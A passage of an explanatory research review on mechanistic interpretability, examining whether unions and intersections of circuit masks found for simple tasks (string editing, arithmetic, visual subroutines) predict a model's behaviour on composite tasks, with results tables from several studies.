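# Can unions and intersections of discovered circuits predict behaviour on unseen composite tasks?

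## What it means to combine circuits, and what would count as a prediction

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. One of its main objects of study is the circuit, a subset of a network's components or connections that is enough to reproduce the network's behaviour on one task. Researchers have found circuits for completing a sentence with the right name, making verbs agree with their subjects, comparing years and reversing strings. Nearly all of this work studies one task at a time, but most requests to a model need several abilities at once. It would therefore be useful to join the circuits of two simple tasks and learn from the result, in advance, how the model will behave on a task that needs both. Whether this is possible is an empirical question, but testing it requires first defining "join" and "in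 advance".

### Networks as graphs, circuits as masks

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind language models. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position. Every component reads from a running total called the residual stream and adds its own output to it, so each component can read what all the earlier ones have written. The network is therefore a graph whose nodes are the components, with an edge from each node to every later one. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that researchers in this field usually study, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports that its graph has 32,491 edges.

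A circuit can be written as a mask, a list with a one for each part of the network to keep and a zero for each part to switch off. The entries can stand for edges, whole attention heads, single activations (the numbers a network computes while processing an input) or weights (the fixed parameters learned in training). *Piggyback* (2018) gives a small example in which masking the weight vector [0.1, 0.9, −0.5, 1] can yield [0, 0.9, −0.5, 0], a different filter made from the same numbers.

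Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found the best-known circuit by hand. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, they studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification. They traced influence backwards from the output and found 26 attention heads that account for most of this behaviour.

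Later methods learn the mask instead. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, freeze the model's weights and minimise a loss with two terms:

loss = mismatch between circuit and full model + λ × number of components kept

Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, works by small adjustments and cannot switch an entry directly from 0 to 1, so each entry can take values between 0 and 1 during training. A "temperature" that rises during training pushes every entry towards 0 or 1, and a final rounding gives the mask. The constant λ sets how strongly training penalises larger circuits. On a string-copying task, λ = 0.01 left 2.2% of the activations and a faithfulness of only 0.23 (1 is a perfect match). With λ = 0.0001 the circuit kept 13.3% and scored 0.94, and with λ = 0.000001 it kept 29.8% and scored 0.999. The size of a circuit is therefore partly the researcher's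 choice. This matters for joining circuits because the union of two large ones can include nearly the whole network, and a union that large would be expected to behave like the whole network.

### What goes in the gap

A component that stays on still needs input from the components that the mask switches off. Ablation means replacing those missing values, and there are several ways to do it.

Zero ablation replaces each ablated value with zero. It is simple, but Wang and colleagues point out that zero is arbitrary and that later components may rely on the usual level of a signal. They got noisy results with it. Mean ablation uses the component's average over some set of inputs, which removes information that varies between inputs, such as which name appears, but keeps what is constant, such as the fact that a name appears at all. Interchange ablation uses the values from a run on a different,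 "corrupted" input. For "The keys on the cabinet", which the model should continue with "are", the corrupted input would be "The key on the cabinet". Hanna and colleagues write each edge's contribution to the next node as i·z + (1 − i)·z′, where i is the mask entry, z is the value in the current run and z′ is the value in the corrupted run.

The choice of ablation method changes the results. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, re-scored the name-completion circuit and found that its score changed when they ablated edges instead of nodes, and fell when they replaced mean ablation with values from other inputs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that patching in activations from other inputs made good scores easier to get, while mean ablation led to much more complete circuits. Both methods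 also leave a good deal of background information flowing through the parts that are supposed to be off. According to Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, circuits found with these methods typically fail when everything outside them is set to zero. A circuit that still works under that condition is a standalone circuit, which Chen and colleagues call a "sheaf".

A full description of a circuit includes both a mask and what replaces the parts of the model that the mask removes. If two masks assume different replacements, it is not obvious that they can be combined.

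### Faithful, minimal, complete

A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour on its task when everything else in the model is ablated. To compare tasks with different scales, Hanna and colleagues normalise it as (m − b′)/(b − b′), where m is the circuit's score, b is the full model's score on normal inputs and b′ is the full model's score on corrupted inputs. If the full model gets 0.8 on normal inputs and −0.2 on corrupted ones, a circuit that gets 0.6 has a faithfulness of 0.8. A circuit is minimal if it contains nothing unnecessary.

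Completeness is harder. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a toy model that runs two identical circuits side by side and answers correctly if either does. Either circuit alone is perfectly faithful but is only half of what the model uses. They test completeness by removing the same set of components from the circuit and the full model, for many different sets, and checking whether the two still perform alike. The name-completion circuit reached 87% of the full model's performance, measured as the margin by which the right name outscores the wrong one. But a targeted search found removals after which the circuit's and model's margins differed by as much as 3.09, compared with the intact model's margin of 3.56.

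Since nobody can try every removal, many papers instead remove the whole circuit and check whether the task fails. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives a perfect circuit a faithfulness of 1 and a "completeness" of 0, where completeness measures what the rest of the network can still do without the circuit. Most discovery methods optimise faithfulness, and Mondorf and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee completeness. A union of two incomplete circuits inherits both sets of omissions. These omissions may never show on the original tasks, which did not need the spare parts that the mask left out, but a composite task might need them.

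### Union, intersection, difference

Once circuits are masks over the same components, ordinary set operations apply. Take a network with eight components, a circuit A for one task and a circuit B for another:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Union | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
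| Intersection | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A minus B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A natural guess is that the union of two circuits should handle a task that needs both abilities, the intersection should be a subroutine that both tasks use, and the difference should be what remains of a larger task once one of its parts is removed. The union idea comes from Mondorf and colleagues, who tried it on string-editing operations. They note that the order of the two circuits matters under mean ablation, because they replace activations outside the union with averages from the first circuit's task. The order makes no difference under zero ablation.

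The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), here 2/5 = 0.4. Dividing by the size of the smaller circuit instead gives the intersection over minimum, here 2/3, which is the fraction of the smaller circuit that the larger one contains. Both measures are hard to interpret without the circuits' sizes, because larger circuits overlap more by chance. Two random masks that each keep 30% of a large network will share about 9% of it and together cover 51%, for an IoU of 0.18. If each keeps 5%, the IoU is below 0.03.

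Overlap is also symmetric, but two circuits can differ in how well they perform each other's tasks. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming the country of a capital city with one for naming the category of a thing ("diamonds, and other…"). The two circuits had a node IoU of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task.

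### Three things that go by the name of composition

The least demanding composite task is to keep two old tasks in one network. The union of a copying circuit and a reversing circuit, for example, should copy when the prompt asks for a copy and reverse when it asks for a reversal. Success means that the two circuits do not interfere with each other, and it requires no new ability. A slightly more demanding version puts two unrelated problems in a single prompt and counts the answer as right only if both parts are. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with pairs of mathematics problems.

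Applying two rules to the same input is a different kind of composition. To determine whether a picture shows a red circle, a network has to identify both colour and shape. Neither step depends on the other, but some part of the network must combine their results, and there is no reason to expect a circuit for colour alone to include that part.

Chaining, g(f(x)), is the most demanding way to combine tasks. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) builds chains from pairs of school mathematics problems. In one pair, the first problem asks for a number of unicorns (6), and the second uses that number as the size of Peter's locker and asks for the size of Timothy's (48). The output of f has to reach the components that compute g in a form they can use. When researchers look for the circuit of g, its input comes straight from the prompt, but in the chain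 it comes from the model's own earlier computation. A component that only passes f's output to g would therefore appear in neither circuit, nor in their union.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) shows theoretically that a model's error rate on single-skill tasks does not constrain what it does in situations that arise only partway through a longer task. Without further assumptions, even perfect accuracy on the single-skill tasks does not rule out failure on the longer one. Unions also do not record order. The "reverse" and "swap" circuits have the same union whether the composite task is reverse-then-swap or swap-then-reverse, so the information that determines the order has to come from the prompt.

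### A mask can only take away

Masking adds nothing to the weights, so if a masked network performs a composite task, the weights that do it were already there. This is a weak finding about the full model, because its weights can contain subnetworks that do tasks the full model can't. Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, took a network with random, untrained weights and raised its accuracy on handwritten digits from 10%, which is chance, to 80% by deleting weights. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, took a large image network with random weights, which could not classify images, and found a subnetwork in it that matches a trained ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark. Fitting a mask to a task is, in effect, a way of training on it, and *Rethinking Fine-Tuning* (2025)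 proposes using it that way for models that handle images and text.

Fitting a mask on the composite task shows only that a suitable subnetwork exists among the 2^N possible subsets of N components. A union of masks fitted on the subtasks is a better test of prediction because the union is fixed before it is run on the composite task.

Even so, the union and the full model can disagree. If the full model does the composite and the union fails, the part circuits lack something that the composite needs. If the union succeeds where the full model fails, then the ability is present in the weights but some component outside the union gets in its way. Both are informative, and in both cases someone who took the union's behaviour as a forecast of the model's would have been wrong. (Adding task vectors, the weight changes left by fine-tuning, does alter the weights, so this limit does not apply there.)

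### What counts as a prediction

A prediction is a forecast about a composite task, made from the circuits of its parts by a rule fixed in advance. The composite must have played no role in finding those circuits. The forecast may concern the full model's accuracy, the accuracy of the combined circuit run by itself, or the components that a search on the composite would find, but the researcher must say which beforehand. The researcher must also choose in advance the value of λ, the type of ablation, whether to use the union or the intersection, and which averages replace the ablated components. Six circuits make 15 possible pairwise unions, and trying each on six tasks gives 90 scores, the best few of which would look impressive even if combining circuits had no systematic effect.

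This is stricter than usual practice in the field, but some researchers ask for at least as much. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study whose standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It argues that interpretability has the same problem, since several of its methods, including circuit discovery, return plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. It proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives. There are three obvious alternatives for combined circuits.

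The simplest prediction is the product of the full model's accuracies on the parts, which needs no circuits. A model that gets 0.9 on one part and 0.8 on the other should get 0.72 on the composite. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) treats this as a property that an ideal reasoning model would have on independent questions, and Hosseini and colleagues use it as the expected score for their chains. It assumes that each part goes as well inside the composite as it does alone and that the errors are independent, as Liu and colleagues spell out for paired problems. If only the independence assumption fails, the joint accuracy still has limits, which *Odds Law* (2026) gives for a task that comes out right only when every stage does. The joint accuracy cannot exceed that of the weakest stage, 0.8 here, or fall below one minus the summed error rates, here 1 − (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.7. A composite score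 of 0.5 would thus mean that at least one part works worse inside the composite than outside it. Most of the models that Hosseini and colleagues tested in 2024 scored below the product, which leaves a shortfall for circuits to explain. If the composite score were 0.5, a circuit-based rule that predicted 0.55 would improve on the product's prediction of 0.72.

Comparing a circuit with random masks of equal size tests whether any subnetwork that large would do as well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, formalize this comparison: a circuit passes if it is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits, a threshold set beforehand. They build the random circuits from complete paths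 between input and output, which is fairer than scattering edges that may not connect to anything. When they varied the size of the random circuits, four published circuits from trained models beat random ones containing 30% of the network, and two of the four still beat those containing 90%. For a union, the random mask has to match the size of the union, not that of either part. A stricter comparison keeps circuit A whole and adds random components until it is as large as the union, which tests whether B's components contribute more than random ones.

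The remaining baseline is each part's circuit alone. Because tasks resemble one another, a circuit for one task often does passably on a composite that contains it. If the union of circuits A and B gets 45% on the composite, while A alone gets 5% and B alone gets 40%, combining them has added five percentage points over B alone.

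## Splitting trained networks into subroutines

In the earliest experiments on this question, researchers started with a network that could already do several things, found the circuit for one of them, and checked whether the rest of the network could still do the others.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for two properties. A network specialises if it uses different weights for different functions, and it reuses if it applies the same weights whenever it needs the same function. In most of their experiments, they trained a network, froze it and learned a mask that selected individual weights for part of the task. They ran the selected weights, or circuit, alone, and also ran the network with the mask inverted. The inverted mask leaves the whole network minus the circuit, which is a difference in the sense of the previous section.

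### Two operations, and one operation twice

To test specialisation, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers modulo 100, with an extra input naming the operation. They used a feedforward network and an LSTM, a recurrent network that works through its input in several steps. Run alone, each circuit scored 100% on its own operation and at most 3% on the other, which looks like clean specialisation. Removing the circuits gave a different picture (accuracy in %):

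| Weights removed | Feedforward, addition | Feedforward, multiplication | LSTM, addition | LSTM, multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Addition circuit | 13 | 69 | 2 | 6 |
| Multiplication circuit | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |

If the two operations had separate weights, removing one would have left the other intact. Only removing addition from the feedforward network came close to this result. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, and the two circuits overlapped most near the inputs and outputs, so removing multiplication also removed many of the weights addition needed. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that inverting a mask works as a test only for weights that are entirely disjoint.

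Reuse turned out to be rarer. They trained networks to compute two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate input and output units for each. They gave the feedforward network one pair at a time, because a network that has to do both sums in a single pass can't share an adder between them. With the circuit for the first sum removed, this network scored 20% on the first sum and 94% on the second. The LSTM scored 2% and 100%. Both networks had learned to add twice. As a check on the method, the researchers copied one pair's input and output weights over to the other pair, so that the hidden layers couldn't tell the pairs apart, and the two masks then overlapped almost perfectly in those layers. (Even the two-adder picture is too simple. When they removed a circuit only from the hidden layers and left the input and output layers whole, both sums stayed at around 90%, so the network held spare copies.)

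Their explanation is that routing is hard to learn. To reuse one adder, a network has to bring it numbers from different places in the same format, then send the results to different destinations. An ordinary network can do this only through its weights, which also transform whatever passes through them, so learning a second adder is easier than learning to deliver numbers to the first. If this is right, it is a problem for combining circuits, because a circuit for addition may only add numbers that arrive at one particular set of inputs.

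### Masks fitted without the composite

One experiment by Csordás and colleagues comes close to a forecast. They trained an LSTM and a transformer on SCAN, a dataset of artificial commands, such as "jump twice", that a network must translate into actions, here "JUMP JUMP". The training set had all kinds of commands, including combinations. They then learned a mask on a restricted set, which had "jump" by itself and other verbs in combinations, but no combination containing "jump". The masked network did much worse than the full network on the missing combinations. Since the weights were frozen, the mask must have removed weights used only for those combinations. In the LSTM, it had removed almost half of the output-layer weights for the "jump" action.

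So a circuit that covered "jump", and "twice" with other verbs, lacked something the model used for "jump twice". Too strong a penalty on circuit size could have produced the same result, but the researchers set the penalty just below the level at which a mask for the full task began to lose accuracy. In transformers trained on five types of school mathematics question, masks fitted on easy questions likewise lost accuracy on hard questions that follow the same rules.

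In a third test, on networks that sort photographs into ten classes, subtraction worked much better when it spared the shared weights. The researchers learned a mask on nine of the classes, which drops only the weights that the tenth class needs and the others don't. This cut accuracy on the missing class by 40 to 60% in a small convolutional network and by nearly 100% in a 110-layer one, while accuracy on the other classes fell little.

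### Taking a conjunction apart

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) pointed out that the SCAN experiment didn't include a search for the parts themselves, such as a subnetwork that implements "repeat" for any verb. They built tasks whose parts they knew in advance, each with a rule C = SR1 & SR2, where SR1 and SR2 are yes-or-no subroutines. In one task, the model receives four images and has to pick the odd one out. In the other three images, one shape is inside another and touches it.

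A model could solve this by computing "inside" and "in contact" separately and combining the answers, or it could learn a single template for the conjunction. To find out which, Lepori and colleagues learned a mask for "inside" on puzzles where contact made no difference. They then used two sets of test puzzles. In one set the odd image breaks only the "inside" condition, and in the other it breaks only the "contact" condition. The two hypotheses predict different results:

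| | Separate subroutines | One template |
|---|---|---|
| "Inside" circuit run alone | Better on "inside" puzzles | Equal on both |
| Model with that circuit removed | Better on "contact" puzzles | Equal on both |

Each vision task combined two of three subroutines: inside, contact and number of shapes. The language tasks used odd-one-out sets of sentences. One had a subroutine for whether the subject is singular and another for whether the verb is, and the other did the same for reflexive pronouns and the nouns they refer to. The models were ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50, which are convolutional image networks, and BERT-Small, a four-layer language model. The researchers also tried a vision transformer but dropped it because it didn't reach 90% on any task.

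In all 16 combinations of architecture, rule and subroutine, the circuit run alone did significantly better on its own subroutine than on the other. Removing the circuit produced a significant difference in eight (five of the twelve in vision and three of the four in language). A rule separates cleanly only if both of its subroutines pass the removal test, and this happened for two of the eight architecture-rule pairs, inside-and-number in ResNet50 and reflexive pronouns in BERT-Small. In other cases only one subroutine separated. ResNet50 models trained on number-and-contact had a compact, separable circuit for contact, while number seemed to be spread more widely through the network. With three trained models per condition, a missing effect may just reflect low statistical power.

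Lepori and colleagues also measured mask overlap in one ResNet50 trained on inside-and-number. Three separately learned masks for "inside" were nearly identical, with an IoU of at least 0.96 in every layer. The masks for "number" agreed less, with an IoU of 0.13 to 0.52. The IoU between the two subroutines was 0.03 to 0.32, and in each layer it was lower than the IoU within either subroutine.

BERT-Small models that started from pretrained weights split into subroutines more reliably than models trained from scratch, although two of the three pretrained models failed to learn the singular pronoun rule. Pretraining ResNet50 on the puzzle images made no clear difference.

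### What the subtraction adds

Running a circuit alone is a weak test, because the mask was fitted to do well on that test. Lepori and colleagues repeated the procedure on networks with random weights and again found subnetworks that did one subroutine better than the other. For ResNet50, the circuits from trained models were not significantly more selective than those from the random networks on any of the six subroutines.

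Removing the circuit distinguished trained networks from random ones better than testing the circuit itself. In a random ResNet50, removal reduced performance on both subroutines to chance, and in random BERT models it often impaired the wrong subroutine. The removal results for trained and random models differed significantly for three of the six ResNet50 subroutines and all four BERT subroutines. This makes sense because the mask's training loss covers only what the circuit does, so if the rest of the network can perform the other subroutine, that is evidence about how the network was organised before the mask was trained.

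The search did have some influence on the remainder, though. For each model and subroutine, the researchers tried 24 combinations of mask settings and kept the one for which removing the resulting subnetwork gave the largest difference between the two subroutines on validation data. They then reused those settings on the random networks instead of searching again, which favours the trained ones. The results are good evidence that clean splits exist in some trained networks, but weaker evidence that someone who fixed the settings in advance would find one.

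### Later work

The dispute is still open. *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) cites both lines of work and calls the evidence on modularity mixed. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) extended the mask approach to GPT-2 Small and Medium and found circuits there for subject–verb agreement and reflexive pronouns.

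Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, found a subnetwork that generalised better than the full model. They trained a small transformer to translate English into Japanese, using sentences in which phrases like "on the table" described only the direct object. On new sentences in which such a phrase described the indirect object ("gave the boy in the garden a book"), the model got 47.0% right. They then fitted a mask on some of the new sentences, and the resulting subnetwork got 91.4% right on others. The subnetwork still relied partly on a method that did not use sentence structure.

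Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, raise the worry that masks miss parts that exist. They apply the removal test in both directions, which neuroscientists call a double dissociation. Removing the part for task A must harm A and spare B, and removing the part for task B must do the reverse. They trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and compared two that have no computation in common. In networks with the tanh activation function, removing individual neurons gave a separation score of 0.00. Rotating the space of activations, so that each new axis mixed many neurons, raised the score to 0.37, and a more flexible linear transformation raised it to 0.47. A removal test can therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong axes. This also complicates unions and intersections, because two circuits found in differently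 rotated spaces have no common list of components.

### From the parts back to the whole

Even a perfect split would not give a way to predict behaviour on unseen composite tasks, because splitting starts from a model that has already learned C. That model contains both computations in some form, together with whatever combines them. A union of the two circuits would need that combining step to perform C, but neither test in *Break It Down* depends on finding it, and Lepori and colleagues report no test of the union on C.

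Identifying a network's subroutines also doesn't show how the network combines them. "Inside and in contact", "inside or in contact" and "one but not both" are three different rules with the same two subroutines, and the union of the masks doesn't show which rule applies. Lepori and colleagues treat the link between having separable parts and handling new combinations as an open question. They note that a system with separate representations of colour and shape can still label a blue circle red if it assigns blue a low prior probability.

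Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, combined the masks for separate rules. They trained small networks on five rules for pairs of seven-bit numbers: a + b, ab, a², b² and the composite a(a + b). During training, they penalised large weights to encourage the networks to use few connections. The union of several rules' masks kept those rules working but did worse on the rest. The union of the addition and multiplication masks cannot compute the composite, because each rule has its own output units. The weights leading to the composite's outputs do not affect the sum or the product, so neither mask keeps them.

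The researchers succeeded when they kept the masks separate and connected the circuits by hand. In one route, they ran the addition circuit, rounded its output to zeros and ones, and fed the result back in, together with a, as input to the multiplication circuit. In the second, they computed a² and ab separately and passed both to the addition circuit. At the two strongest penalties shown, both routes matched or beat the full network's accuracy on a(a + b). That is a modest target, because the full network's accuracy was as low as 78% in some runs. They scored each bit separately, so guessing would get about half right. The network had also trained on a(a + b), so this was not an unseen composite.

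Here the researchers supplied the routing that Csordás and colleagues think ordinary networks struggle to learn. They chose the order of operations, and the task's design ensured that each circuit's output was in the right format for the next circuit to use as input. The network has no connection from its outputs back to its inputs, so the success of the hand-built chain doesn't show whether the network would compute a new composite by itself.

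## Joining string-editing circuits in pairs

Shi, Ouyang and Qian decided by hand how one circuit's output would reach the next. Mondorf and colleagues used a simpler method, merging two circuits' masks and running the resulting network. They found circuits for ten string-editing operations in one transformer, took the unions of some pairs, and tested each union on its two original operations and on others. Some unions could perform an operation that neither circuit could perform alone, but every union got worse at both of its original operations.

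### Ten operations and one model

The operations come from PCFG SET, a dataset of artificial editing instructions introduced in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019). Six of them edit one string, and four take two strings separated by a comma:

| Operation | Prompt | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| copy | copy A B C D | A B C D |
| echo | echo A B C D | A B C D D |
| repeat | repeat A B C D | A B C D A B C D |
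| reverse | reverse A B C D | D C B A |
| swap | swap A B C D | D B C A |
| shift | shift A B C D | B C D A |
| append | append A B , C D | A B C D |
| prepend | prepend A B , C D | C D A B |
| remove_first | remove_first A B , C D | C D |
| remove_second | remove_second A B , C D | A B |

The grammar allows nesting to any depth. Given "append swap F G H , repeat I J", a model has to swap the ends of F G H, repeat I J and join the results, which gives H G F I J I J.

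The model is a transformer with about 58 million parameters, with a six-layer encoder and a six-layer decoder. The encoder processes the whole prompt, and the decoder then generates the answer one symbol at a time, using cross-attention to draw on the encoder's output. Mondorf and colleagues trained the model on around 83,000 examples covering all ten operations and combinations of them. They counted an answer as correct only if every symbol was right. On test sets that each used a single operation, the model scored at least 94% on the six one-string operations and at least 97% on the two removals, but only 85% on append and 83% on prepend.

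### Finding the circuits

Each mask has 15,360 entries, one for every output of the model's 30 attention and feed-forward modules, which have 512 outputs each. For each operation, the researchers generated 16,000 examples to fit the mask and 4,000 to test it. The mismatch term in their loss compares the probabilities that the circuit and the full model give to each output symbol, so the circuit has to reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its right answers. They replaced each switched-off activation with its average over all text positions in examples of the same operation.

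To check that this search finds the right components, they tested it on networks whose circuits they already knew. They wrote programs for copy, echo, reverse and swap in RASP, a language for describing what transformers compute, and used Tracr to compile each program into the weights of a small transformer. The search recovered the compiled circuits neuron by neuron. The echo program was right only 42% of the time, and its circuit faithfully reproduced that flawed behaviour. This is good evidence that the search works on small, tidy networks handling strings of four symbols, but it doesn't test unions, because each program was compiled into a separate network.

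In the trained model, the circuits for one-string operations kept between 13% (copy) and 20% (repeat) of the activations. About three quarters of the decoder activations kept in the copy circuit were in cross-attention, as one would expect for a task that only moves symbols from input to output. The circuits for two-string operations kept between 16% and 39%. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that harder operations use more of the network, but the sizes of the two groups are hard to compare because they used a size penalty ten times weaker for the two-string operations. Weakening the penalty by the same factor on repeat enlarged its circuit from 19.9% to 32.4%. Five runs of the search on prepend with different random seeds gave identical masks.

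### One circuit on another's task

Faithfulness in this study is one minus a normalised distance between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's. On their own tasks, all six one-string circuits scored above 0.94, and the two-string circuits between 0.90 and 0.99.

A circuit's score on another circuit's task can be misleading. The copy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.64 on swap, but it was mostly still copying. Swap changes only the first and last symbols, so a circuit that copies the whole string still gets the middle right. When the researchers counted only the symbols on which the two operations differ, the score fell to 0.01.

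Accuracy on whole strings avoids this problem. The rows below are circuits and the columns are the tasks they ran on (accuracy in %):

| Circuit | copy | echo | repeat | reverse | swap | shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| copy | 99 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 16 | 1 |
| echo | 83 | 93 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| repeat | 90 | 6 | 86 | 12 | 21 | 1 |
| reverse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96 | 1 | 0 |
| swap | 65 | 0 | 0 | 27 | 94 | 7 |
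| shift | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 95 |

The repeat circuit can copy, but the copy circuit can't repeat, even though repeating a string is just copying it twice. The reverse circuit's score of zero on copy is more surprising. The examples for each operation included some that applied it to its own output, so the reverse circuit was fitted partly on prompts like "reverse reverse A B C", whose correct answer is the original string. It may therefore fail to copy because the instruction is unfamiliar, rather than because of the output it has to produce.

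Most pairs of circuits had an IoU between 0.20 and 0.30, but the reverse, swap and shift circuits overlapped more, at 0.36 to 0.42. These overlaps predict the accuracies in the table poorly. For example, the repeat circuit contains 42% of the copy circuit and copies 90% of strings correctly, while the reverse circuit contains 57% of it and copies no strings correctly.

### Whose averages fill the gap

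Mondorf and colleagues fill the gap outside a union with the first circuit's averages, so the order of the two circuits matters.

Suppose an activation outside both the repeat and reverse circuits averages 0.2 on repeat prompts and 0.9 on reverse prompts. It is fixed at 0.2 in repeat ∪ reverse and at 0.9 in reverse ∪ repeat. The two unions have the same mask but are different networks, and they can give different answers to the same prompt. The difference could be large, because averages over repeat prompts still encode the "repeat" instruction. In repeat ∪ reverse, the reverse circuit's components therefore run alongside fixed activations that differ from those used when the researchers fitted their mask.

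Zero ablation would avoid this problem, but the researchers found zero-ablated circuits less faithful, and all the unions they report use mean ablation. They also define the intersection of two circuits, but every combination they score is a union.

### Gains and losses

Mondorf and colleagues report five unions, two in the main text and three in an appendix. The table shows what happened to each union's own two tasks and to the task on which it most improved over the better of its parts. In each cell, the first number is the accuracy of the relevant circuit alone (the better one, in the last column), and the second is the accuracy of the union (in %):

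| Union | First circuit's task | Second circuit's task | A task that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| repeat ∪ reverse | repeat: 86 → 69 | reverse: 96 → 10 | echo: 6 → 78 |
| swap ∪ reverse | swap: 94 → 60 | reverse: 96 → 45 | shift: 7 → 33 |
| swap ∪ repeat | swap: 94 → 84 | repeat: 86 → 0 | reverse: 27 → 56 |
| shift ∪ echo | shift: 95 → 56 | echo: 93 → 46 | copy: 83 → 94 |
| reverse ∪ echo | reverse: 96 → 80 | echo: 93 → 6 | swap: 8 → 27 |

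(For reverse ∪ echo on swap, Mondorf and colleagues give 31% in their text and 27% in their figure. Either is a clear gain over 8%.)

On echo, the repeat circuit gets 6% and the reverse circuit gets 0%, but their union gets 78%. Swap ∪ repeat also improves on shift, from 7% to 31%.

The losses are just as large. Every activation in the repeat circuit is still on in swap ∪ repeat, yet the union cannot repeat any string. A union therefore does not always keep the abilities of its parts, at least when the averages come from only one of them. Adding a component can disrupt a computation that worked without it, and so can changing the constants around that computation.

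In all five unions in the table, accuracy held up better on the first circuit's task than on the second's, a pattern that Mondorf and colleagues don't discuss. Mean accuracy fell from 93% to 70% on the tasks named first, and from 93% to 21% on the tasks named second. This would be expected if much of the damage comes from the averages, because each union uses the first circuit's averages. But there are only five unions, and the first circuits may simply have been more robust. Running each union in the opposite order would settle the question, as would running the reverse circuit alone with repeat's averages. If changing the averages alone cut that circuit's accuracy on reverse from 96% to around 10%, the added components would not be the cause.

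The researchers say that when at least one of the two circuits can do a task, the union's accuracy is generally a blend of the two circuits' accuracies. This fits repeat ∪ reverse on copy, where the circuits score 90% and 0% and the union scores 80%. It doesn't fit the same union on reverse, where the circuits score 12% and 96% and the union scores 10%, lower than either. Across the 12 scores for the two unions in the main text, predicting the average of the two circuits' accuracies is off by about 23 percentage points on average, while predicting the first circuit's accuracy alone is off by about 17. Neither rule was fixed in advance, and neither predicts well.

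### Why echo?

Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the gains may arise because adding the second circuit shifts the first circuit's activations towards those of the second, possibly into a region that suits another task the model can do. For repeat ∪ reverse, that task would be echo, and the union loses some accuracy on repeat.

It is easy to make this sound right by adding detail. Repeat and echo both begin by writing out the string. Repeat then goes back to the first symbol, whereas echo writes the last symbol again and stops. Reverse starts with the last symbol, so perhaps its circuit pushes the model towards the end of the string when repeat would return to the beginning.

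But the same reasoning explains the result for swap ∪ reverse much less well. For A B C D, swap and reverse both begin by writing D, while shift begins with B, yet shift improved. The explanation is also compatible with nearly any outcome, because the model can do all six one-string operations and the change in activations could in principle lead to any of them. Testing it would require measuring where the union's activations lie and predicting from this which task will improve. The researchers present the idea as a possibility and report no such measurement.

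There is a plainer explanation. The full model gets 99.9% on echo, and the prompt asks for an echo. Switching more of the model back on may simply restore enough of the machinery that it uses for echo anyway. The overlap figures allow a rough check. Half of the echo circuit lies inside the repeat circuit and 46% of it lies inside the reverse circuit, so their union contains between 50% and 96% of it, depending on how far those two shares coincide. The corresponding range for swap ∪ repeat is 50% to 99%. Yet repeat ∪ reverse gets 78% on echo and swap ∪ repeat gets only 13%. If restored machinery is the explanation, it must matter a great deal which components return, or which averages surround them. (The averages come from repeat in the successful union and from swap in the other.)

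The scoring rule also makes the gain look more sudden than it may have been. The repeat circuit got only 6% of whole strings right on echo, but its faithfulness was already 0.83 over all symbols and 0.64 on the symbols where the two operations differ. If an answer has ten symbols and errors on them are independent, raising per-symbol accuracy from 75.5% to 97.5% raises whole-string accuracy from 6% to 78%. The union may therefore have repaired something that nearly worked rather than created a new ability.

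### No random mask of the same size

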